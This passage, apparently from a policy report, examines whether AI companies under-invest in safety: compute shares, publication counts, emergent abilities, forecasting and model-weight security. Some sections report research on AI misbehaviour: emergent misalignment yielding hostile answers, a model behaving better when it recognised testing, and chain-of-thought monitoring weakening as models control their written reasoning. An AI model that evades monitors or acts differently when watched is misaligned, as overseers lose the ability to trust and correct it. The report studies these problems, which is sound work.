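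The two forces also depend on each other. Waymo chooses to publish its mileage and analysis, but its crash counts come from reports it is required to file. Passengers can trust those counts more because a regulator can punish false reports. Changing the reporting rules can therefore affect what customers can learn. NHTSA amended its reporting order in June 2025, and Waymo (2025) had to explain the change to people who use its data.

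### The conditions that made correction possible

Where companies corrected their failures fastest, the victims knew what had happened. Cursor's users noticed when it logged them out, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the false promise.

The victims also knew whom to blame. Air Canada's chatbot was on Air Canada's website, and a robotaxi carries its operator's name. The Autopilot case was harder because a human driver shared control, and a jury didn't divide the responsibility until six years after the crash.

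Quick feedback made it easier to connect the harm with its cause. OpenAI could see within hours what users thought of its flattering update and return to the previous version. Harm that develops over months of conversation gives a much weaker signal, especially if the user enjoys the conversations.

The failures were also frequent and similar enough to count. Waymo had 183 injury crashes to learn from and compare with human driving, but only three crashes with serious injuries. A company can measure fairly quickly how a software change affects common errors, but not how it affects a kind of accident that has never happened.

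These conditions make correction possible, but a company also needs a reason to act, and Waymo's passengers gave it little reason in the school-bus case. Chatbot errors and car crashes are therefore favourable cases for self-correction, and success with them is weak evidence that markets will correct failures that are rare, hard to trace or harmful mainly to outsiders.

### Data that would isolate the market's part

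Economists often use an event study to measure how investors punish a company. They estimate how the company's shares would normally have moved on the day of the bad news, and treat the difference between that and the actual move as the effect of the news. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally move in line with the market. If its shares fall 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, the unexplained 2% is a loss of $200 million. If investors expect fines, compensation and repairs to cost $50 million, the other $150 million is roughly what they expect the company to lose in future business.

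This method separates losses due to the market's reaction from legal penalties, and economists have used it to compare harms to different kinds of victim. Studies of companies that cheat their customers often find share-price losses well above the legal penalties. But a 2005 paper by Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that when American companies broke environmental laws, their share-price losses were about the same size as the legal penalties. Investors apparently expected the companies to lose almost no business over pollution that harmed people other than their customers. If AI companies are similar, they will lose business when they fail their customers, but harming other people will bring them little loss beyond legal penalties.

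Nobody can tell from one day's share prices whether markets correct AI failures. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot included a false statement about a telescope, but investors were probably more worried about losing ground to Microsoft than about the error. On the day California suspended Cruise's permits, its parent company, General Motors, also reported quarterly results, and a strike spread to one of General Motors' most profitable factories. Share prices also respond to AI's successes. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) recalls that shares in Teleperformance, a call-centre company, fell sharply after Klarna's 2024 announcement about its chatbot. A useful study would need many incidents, but many of the companies involved, such as Anysphere, have no publicly traded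 shares.

Sales data could be better evidence, and some already exist for robotaxis. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, the most in any month so far. Researchers could compare rides in a city before and after an incident with rides in similar cities over the same weeks. They would have to exclude periods when a regulator restricted the service or when Waymo changed its prices or the number of cars. If rides fell after crashes that hurt passengers but not after crashes that hurt pedestrians, that would be good evidence that this market protects customers much better than it protects other people on the road.

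## What AI companies spend on safety research

It is hard to find out what AI companies spend on research that might prevent failures, because accounting rules don't require them to report it. A company listed in the United States must disclose its total spending on research and development (R&D), but not how much of that went on safety. This applies to Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, to Meta, and to Anthropic, which filed a prospectus in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this warning doesn't show how much the company spends on reducing those risks.

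### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published a partial figure for its spending on safety research. In September 2026, it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company divides its computing power, or compute, among other topics. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D between July 13 and July 20 went to safety research. Counting only AI-based R&D work, the share was about 12%.

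Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. The company left out research that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses. It chose to measure compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An inspector can count chips and hours more easily than judge what a researcher is working on.

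Safety's share of compute is a poor guide to its share of the budget, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model does. If a developer spends $100 million on research compute and $50 million on researchers, and safety gets 6% of the compute spending and a fifth of the researcher spending, then safety gets $16 million of the $150 million, or about 11%.

Safety research's share of compute also depends on how much compute the company's other work is using at the time. If safety research always uses 6 units, its share is 6% during a training run that brings the company's total to 100 units, and 15% after the run ends and the total drops to 40.

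Research is only part of what Anthropic spends on safety. One automated system checks what the company's AI agents are about to do. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the roughly 50 with the highest priority. A company that relies on agents has a commercial reason to pay for this monitoring even if it funds no safety research.

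Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company, but confidentiality may limit what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed breakdown of safety compute could be hard to publish for the same reason, since it would give rivals clues about how Anthropic uses the rest of its compute.

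### Money and staff at other companies

Anthropic says comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. Even if OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI published a percentage, it would not be comparable with Anthropic's 6% unless both companies had counted the same things.

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic donors, announced a fund of just over $10 million for independent safety research. The fund shows that rival developers can pool money for safety, but $10 million is far less than it costs to train frontier models.

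Google DeepMind researchers wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. That same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. His estimate excludes people who worked on ordinary misuse or reliability. These figures don't cover Meta or xAI.

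Staff numbers are also becoming a worse measure of effort. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan, but Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A safety team could therefore double its output without hiring anyone, if it had enough compute.

Independent safety indices grade AI companies but don't measure their spending on safety research. In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and both Meta and xAI a D. Its reviewers relied on evidence such as published policies, research and answers to a survey. A company could therefore earn a better grade by disclosing more about its existing work, without increasing its safety budget.

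### What the companies publish

Research papers are easier to count than spending. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. An OpenAI model classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, based on their titles and abstracts. This category is fairly broad, since it includes policy research and work on ethics and bias.

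Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', with credit for each paper split among institutions in proportion to their number of authors. Companies therefore don't seem to neglect safety in what they publish, at least compared with universities.

AI companies' most influential safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while ethics and bias were far more prominent in academic research. To find work on high-risk uses and problems after release, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "hallucinations". They found 67 company papers (4% of the company total) and 217 university papers (6% of the university total). The table shows their counts as rates.

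| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medical | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
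| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and inaccuracy is the fault on this list that customers are most likely to notice. Excluding accuracy, the companies' share falls to about 3%, against 5% for universities. The largest gaps are in medicine and misinformation. The misinformation gap fits the idea that companies study what hurts their sales, because misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer. The medicine gap fits less well, since a hospital that buys an AI system cares a lot about its mistakes.

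The evidence is thin, though, because several rows contain fewer than ten company papers and a keyword can match papers unrelated to safety. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers also counted as safety and reliability research, so many of the others may just describe uses of AI.

Strauss and colleagues accuse companies of severely neglecting the risks of AI in use, and blame commercial incentives. But universities, which have no chatbot to sell, still reached only 6%. A shortage of data may explain part of this, because university researchers can't see companies' records of how people use their models. Companies can study those records but have less freedom to publish what they find, and may face lawsuits if they do. No paper in the sample from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although similar concerns now appear in the lawsuits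 against OpenAI.

Publication counts also miss research that a company keeps private. The number of public papers appears to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Another count, *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind with the other two because its data come from an index of papers rather than a blog. Counts like these are a poor guide to spending but a better guide to spillovers, because other developers can use only the research they can read.

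### OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's promise to stop

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute.

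The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company were using 1,000 units a year by the fourth year, the team's share would be 0.5%. OpenAI did not explain publicly how it would calculate the 20%, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise. The four years do not end until mid-2027, and alignment research in other teams might count towards the total. If Fortune's sources are right, however, OpenAI did not give the team the compute it had promised.

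Anthropic made a different kind of promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023, according to its *Transparency Hub*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that Anthropic pledged that if it believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, it removed its commitment to slow or stop even if its competitors did not.

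Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. In October, Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises. Amodei also listed costly things the company had done for safety, including strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and a recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At a market value of about $1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $50 billion, but it counts as spending on safety research only if the fund pays for such research.

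The old policy set no safety budget, but it gave Anthropic a strong financial reason to fund safety research. If that research fell behind, the company would have to give up its next model, so a safety result that let training continue could be worth billions of dollars. The revision weakens that incentive. This matters less if Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway, and Kaplan's argument is what the racing models would predict from a firm that expects its rivals to continue.

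Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now sets out the company's goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Critics disagree about what it should do instead. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary chatbot errors. Calvin objects mainly to weaker protection against those catastrophes. A larger budget would not satisfy both critics unless the company also changed what it studies.

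### How the definition changes the share

Much safety research also improves the product, as human feedback did for ChatGPT, so the safety share depends heavily on how a company classifies mixed work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for R&D that improves capabilities, 4% for other R&D and 4% for safety classifiers. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other R&D is safety research, the same company could report any of these figures:

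| What counts as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research alone | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research alone | R&D compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and a quarter of capabilities R&D | R&D compute | 29.4% |

The last row assumes that a quarter of the capabilities work also makes models safer. Dean and Larsen would count all such mixed work as capabilities research, because they want to verify a slowdown and a company could otherwise evade it by relabeling its work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) make the same choice. They consider it much worse to miss research that speeds up AI than to count some that doesn't, and they accept that the boundary is too unclear to measure perfectly.

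A narrow definition of safety research also helps in judging under-investment, because any shortfall is more likely in research that does not improve the product. Such research can still be profitable, since a safeguard that adds nothing to a model's abilities may persuade a bank to buy the model.

### Disclosures that would settle more

None of these figures shows whether companies under-invest. Jones's estimate of what society should spend is not directly comparable, because it is a share of GDP rather than of one company's compute. A trend would be somewhat more informative, but safety compute can grow even while its share falls. If a company doubles its R&D compute while the safety share drops from 6% to 4%, safety research gets a third more compute than before.

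Regular, audited reports would at least show the trend. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log all its computing work, publish the breakdown perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it has classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result. They think extra precautions could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the method could detect a large cut in capabilities research but could not reliably measure a safety share of only 4% or 6%.

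AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler way to check that a company uses the compute it must reserve for safety as intended. The company would publish nearly all the code and results from that compute, so auditors would not have to decide which projects were really about safety. It would hesitate to use the compute for valuable capabilities research, since rivals could copy the work. The rule would also let others benefit from safety findings that would otherwise stay private, but it works badly for security research because attackers could read the results.

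Whether a company under-invests depends on what an additional dollar would achieve, so the most useful evidence would be the safety projects that companies turn down. OpenAI's reported refusals of compute are only weak evidence of this kind, because almost every research team wants more compute than it gets. A company could tell an auditor what each rejected project would have cost, what it was expected to achieve and why it was turned down. If many were cheap and promising but would mainly have helped other developers or the public, that would be strong evidence that the company under-invests. A larger budget would probably do little good if most of the rejected projects were weak ideas.

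## Research on emergent capabilities and whether it pays

Kraprayoon's first example of research that companies will neglect is the study of emergent capabilities, because it earns little money in the short term. Whether that is right depends partly on how these capabilities arise. If they appear without warning, studying them is slow and speculative, much like the basic research that Arrow expected firms to avoid. But if researchers can forecast them from small models, a developer can also use the forecasts to plan its next product.

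### Sudden abilities and harsh scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Its examples come mostly from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they had about 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google later trained a model about three times as large without the design change they had suggested, and it beat chance.

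In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. If the chance of getting each step right is *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*^10.

| Success at each step | Steps right, on average | Success at the whole task |
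|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A model whose per-step accuracy improves from 80% to 95% gets only 1.5 more steps right on average, but completes more than five times as many tasks. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. The model in the first row completes about one task in 1,000, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 tasks and appear to have no ability.

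Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden gains became gradual. They also examined abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in a large collection of benchmarks. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that such rules can hide progress, but thought this was an incomplete explanation.

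The reply makes sudden jumps in capability much less mysterious, but they can still be dangerous. A hacker who needs ten steps to break into a network gains little from completing eight, so the harm to the victim depends on success at the whole task. A tester who measures single steps has a better chance of seeing the jump coming, though small errors still grow quickly. If the forecast success rate for each step is 95%, give or take two points, the forecast for all ten steps runs from 48% to 74%.

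Some jumps also remain under more lenient scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large exam-style benchmarks began to improve only after a model's training error fell below a certain point, even when the score gave partial credit.

Chance may explain some of the rest. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, varying only the random starting point among models of the same size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly hadn't. The share in the successful group rose gradually with model size. A developer that trains one model at each size would see a sudden jump in performance when a model first landed in that group, but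 the jump wouldn't show that smaller models can't learn the skill.

### What researchers can predict

Researchers can use smaller models to predict fairly well a larger model's average error at guessing the next piece of text, but predicting what the larger model will be able to do is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). In the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend.

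A method from November 2026 does much better. A small model that scores zero on a hard test gives researchers no trend to extend, so van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave the models hints, such as part of a worked solution. Scores then rose smoothly with both the size of the model and the amount of help. In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aC* + *bH* + *c*)),

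where *C* is the logarithm (base 10) of the computing used in training, *H* is the share of the solution shown, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to the small models' scores. If *b* is three times *a*, showing another tenth of the solution helps as much as doubling the training compute. Setting *H* to zero and *C* to the size of a planned model gives a forecast of how it will do without help.

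Across the models and tests the researchers compared, the median forecasting error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, the target model scored 25.9% on a test of school mathematics. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, the researchers forecast that score to within three points, while the standard method's forecast was 13 points too low.

This is good evidence that researchers can forecast at least some abilities that look sudden. But somebody must first write the test and usually the solutions, so the method can't reveal an ability nobody has thought to test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training often draws out abilities a model already had, so models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely.

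Training can unexpectedly change a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, which suggests that the model had learned from the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

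Unlike the jumps that Wei and colleagues described, which came with larger models, emergent misalignment comes from a narrow change in training. It is harder to forecast in one respect, because a tester who knows that a company has trained its model to write code has no obvious reason to ask the model about enslaving humans.

### What the research costs

The memo describes a broad research programme. It includes the science of scaling, which covers the forecasts above, and evaluations of whether a model can deceive its users or help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also includes research to explain how models learn and reason, most of which is interpretability.

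Costs depend heavily on the size of the model. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training the largest model in the school-mathematics example, which takes 10^23 operations, costs about $140,000. Training a model with 1,000 times as much compute costs about $140 million. To study the role of chance properly, a researcher might want to train each model 80 times, which would cost about $11 million for the first model and $11 billion for the second. Nobody will pay $11 billion for this, so researchers have to study chance in small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones.

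Evaluations don't require training a new model, but the most dangerous ones need secure facilities and skilled staff. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026 after AI agents in one test acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams tightened controls on internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered their test designs before AISI resumed most of its testing.

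Researchers need access to the models as well as money. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3's answers because OpenAI let the public query it. Other companies had published neither their models nor the models' answers, so for most of those models the researchers had to use published scores. Interpretability research usually requires a model's weights, which leading developers rarely share. AISI has "priority access to top models", but most university researchers don't. *Expert Survey*, a summary from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that limited access impedes research and recommends that companies waive their charges for poorly funded groups.

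A company's own researchers may be the only people able to study a new model before its release, and a larger public budget wouldn't remove that advantage. If the company has no reason to do the work, it may not get done at all.

### A survey of 53 experts

The memo refers to "substantial expert consensus" about which research matters most. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of this. It listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew about. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025, roughly half of them from universities.

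The experts rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called these importance and tractability, and multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

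| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and how particular abilities scale | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
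| Evaluations of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Emergence ranked first, but only three or four people rated it. If one more expert had rated its importance at 3, the average would have fallen to 4.5 and emergence would have dropped to joint fourth. The result for hidden abilities is more reliable, because 16 people rated it. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, and warn readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

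The respondents may also have favoured their own fields, since most invitations went to people who had published on the listed topics. Kraprayoon co-wrote the survey, so the survey is not independent support for the memo.

The tractability question is still useful because it concerns what additional money would achieve, and under-investment depends on that. Another $10 million would pay for itself if it had even a 0.1% chance of preventing $10 billion of damage. Experts who agreed that the money would bring "significant, measurable advancements" were not estimating that chance, but 0.1% is a low threshold. The experts did not say whether companies would provide the money anyway.

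One respondent worried that research on emergence would also help developers build more capable models, which could cancel out its safety benefits. If so, the research is less valuable to society than its score suggests and more profitable for companies than Kraprayoon assumes.

### What a developer earns from it

Kraprayoon's claim that this research brings little commercial return is most convincing for evaluations of dangerous abilities. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a danger that takes two months to fix, during which the developer loses $100 million a month in profit. The test costs the developer $22 million on average. If releasing the dangerous model would cost the developer $150 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the test saves it only $15 million on average, so the developer skips it. But if the release would do $1 billion of harm in total, the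 test is worth $100 million to society.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies can have an incentive to understate what a model can do so that it meets regulatory standards. They suggest that this might lead companies to spend too little on looking for hidden abilities. They also note that Anthropic has done some of this work.

Rivals can copy much of what a company learns. Van Adrichem and colleagues released their code and data, so any developer can use their forecasting method for free. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, argues that companies and countries can share much safety research at little competitive cost. The low competitive cost makes sharing easier, but it also suggests that a company gains little advantage over its rivals by funding such research.

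The claim that private markets under-invest is much weaker for the science of scaling. Suppose a developer must choose between two designs for its next model, and the better one is worth $100 million more. If forecasts cut its chance of choosing badly from 30% to 10%, they are worth $20 million. OpenAI was already making such forecasts before it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it predicted the model's success on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

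Companies want better forecasts because experiments, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The four researchers, three of them affiliated with Meta, showed that models with only four million weights can reveal reliable trends. Each model takes less than an hour to train on one chip, although researchers may have to try about 256 combinations of settings at each size. The team used this approach to answer a design question that had once taken the field years to settle.

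A company that pays for such methods to improve its products can also use them to forecast dangerous abilities. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention both uses. The main extra cost is writing suitable tests, which is small compared with the cost of developing the method. Companies may therefore do most of the science for commercial reasons and still not apply it to safety.

Interpretability research falls somewhere in between. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have paid for teams to study what happens inside models, although they could have waited for one another's results. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used interpretability to check whether the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Such findings help Anthropic decide whether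 a product is ready and are hard to buy from anyone else.

But a company may cut back on methods that don't soon prove useful. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would put less effort into a popular technique for breaking a model's activity into recognisable concepts, because simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests. The decision may have been a sensible use of money, but it also fits Arrow's view that firms are least willing to fund the research whose value is most uncertain.

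Customers create some demand for all this work. According to Singapore AISI, worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents, so a developer that understood its models better could sell more of them. The same report says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, the companies had too little reason to use what researchers already knew, and more research would not solve that problem.

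### Who paid for the main findings

If companies had no reason to study emergence, universities, charities and governments would have made nearly all the important discoveries about it. The table lists the employers of the researchers who made four of these discoveries, and other funders where known.

| Finding | Employers and known funders | Main kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow (2022) | Mostly Google, with DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina | Company |
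| Harsh scoring creates many of the jumps (2023) | Stanford | University |
| Only 18 of 46 tasks improve predictably (2025) | New York University, with grants from South Korea's science ministry, Samsung and the US National Science Foundation | Government and company |
| Narrow training can change behaviour broadly (2025) | Truthful AI, a non-profit, with researchers elsewhere | Charity |

Four well-known findings are too few to show how much of the field each group funds, but they do show that companies pay for some fundamental work and publish it. University researchers did more of the checking in these four cases, as one would expect if a discovery brings a company prestige while a correction mostly helps everyone else.

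Emergent misalignment shows how the two kinds of funding can complement each other. Researchers outside the leading developers discovered it, but they needed OpenAI's service for customising GPT-4o. OpenAI then studied the effect itself and reported in June 2025 that the training had strengthened patterns inside the model associated with morally dubious characters, and that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate, since customers could accidentally spoil a model when customising it.

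Charities also pay for work that companies would find hard to sell. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. It also supported Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress, and research on tasks that larger models do worse on. This money may have reduced the shortfall in private funding, but a company can also spend less when it knows a charity will pay.

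### Whether understanding is keeping pace

Developers monitor AI agents partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. A second model usually does most of the reading. This monitoring works only if the written reasoning reveals what the agent is really doing. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

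AISI had warned of the decline in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report that drew on 25 interviews with experts. Researchers therefore understood the direction of the change better than its speed. In October, AISI also said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

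This is fairly good evidence that understanding is falling behind in at least one important area, but weaker evidence of under-investment, because the problem may be too hard for more money to solve quickly. AISI's work is also publicly funded, so its measurement of the decline provides little evidence of what the market would have done alone.

OpenAI has studied the same problem, however. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at how different stages of training affect two rough indicators: how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Better initial training improved unwritten reasoning, and some later training increased control over what models write. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It published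 this although the conclusion is awkward for a company that relies on such monitoring to argue that its models are safe.

The finding counts against the idea that companies won't pay to understand their models. But it also shows why a developer that earns a good return from studying a problem may still not fix it. Some of the changes that make a model harder to monitor also make it better at reasoning, which customers pay for, so fixing the problem can lose the developer money.

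### Forecasts made in advance

Developers could settle much of this by recording forecasts before each large training run. The forecasts would cover abilities they want to sell, such as programming, and abilities that endanger outsiders, such as helping with a biological attack. An auditor would later publish how large the errors were, without revealing the dangerous tests. If developers forecast both kinds about equally well, commercial incentives are probably producing enough of this research. If they came within four points on programming but made no forecasts of dangerous abilities, they would be neglecting the research that doesn't pay. The two sets of tasks would have to be similar in length and difficulty, since some abilities are harder to forecast than others.

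A second test would cover dangers that nobody thinks to forecast. Developers could give outside researchers early access to some new models, chosen at random, and a fixed budget to study each one. The auditor would count the serious faults the researchers found that the developer had missed. If researchers with a $1 million budget regularly found faults that would have caused many millions of dollars of harm, developers would be under-investing in the search for them. If the researchers rarely found anything new, the case for paying them would be much weaker.

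## Securing AI infrastructure against nation-states

A developer that studies its own models can use what it learns in its next model. The return on protecting those models from a foreign government is less obvious, because success means that nothing happens. Whether companies spend too little on this protection depends on how much of the damage from a theft they would bear, and on whether they and their suppliers can agree on what to build.

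### What needs protecting

Model weights are the most obvious target. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards and without paying to train it. Training clusters, the thousands of linked chips used to train models, also need protection, because an intruder could hide a fault in a model by tampering with it during training.

Securing AI infrastructure also means securing the chips and their suppliers. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish says that China obtained many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter partly through less secure contractors. This happened even though the US government had strong reasons to protect the designs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that research know-how needs protection too. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because a researcher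 can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

RAND also created the scale usually used to rate how well a developer protects its models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and ordinary insiders |
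| SL4 | Most state operations, if the developer is not a top target |
| SL5 | The most capable states, even when the developer is a top target |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the highest security level would require. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier developers, data centre operators and government. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

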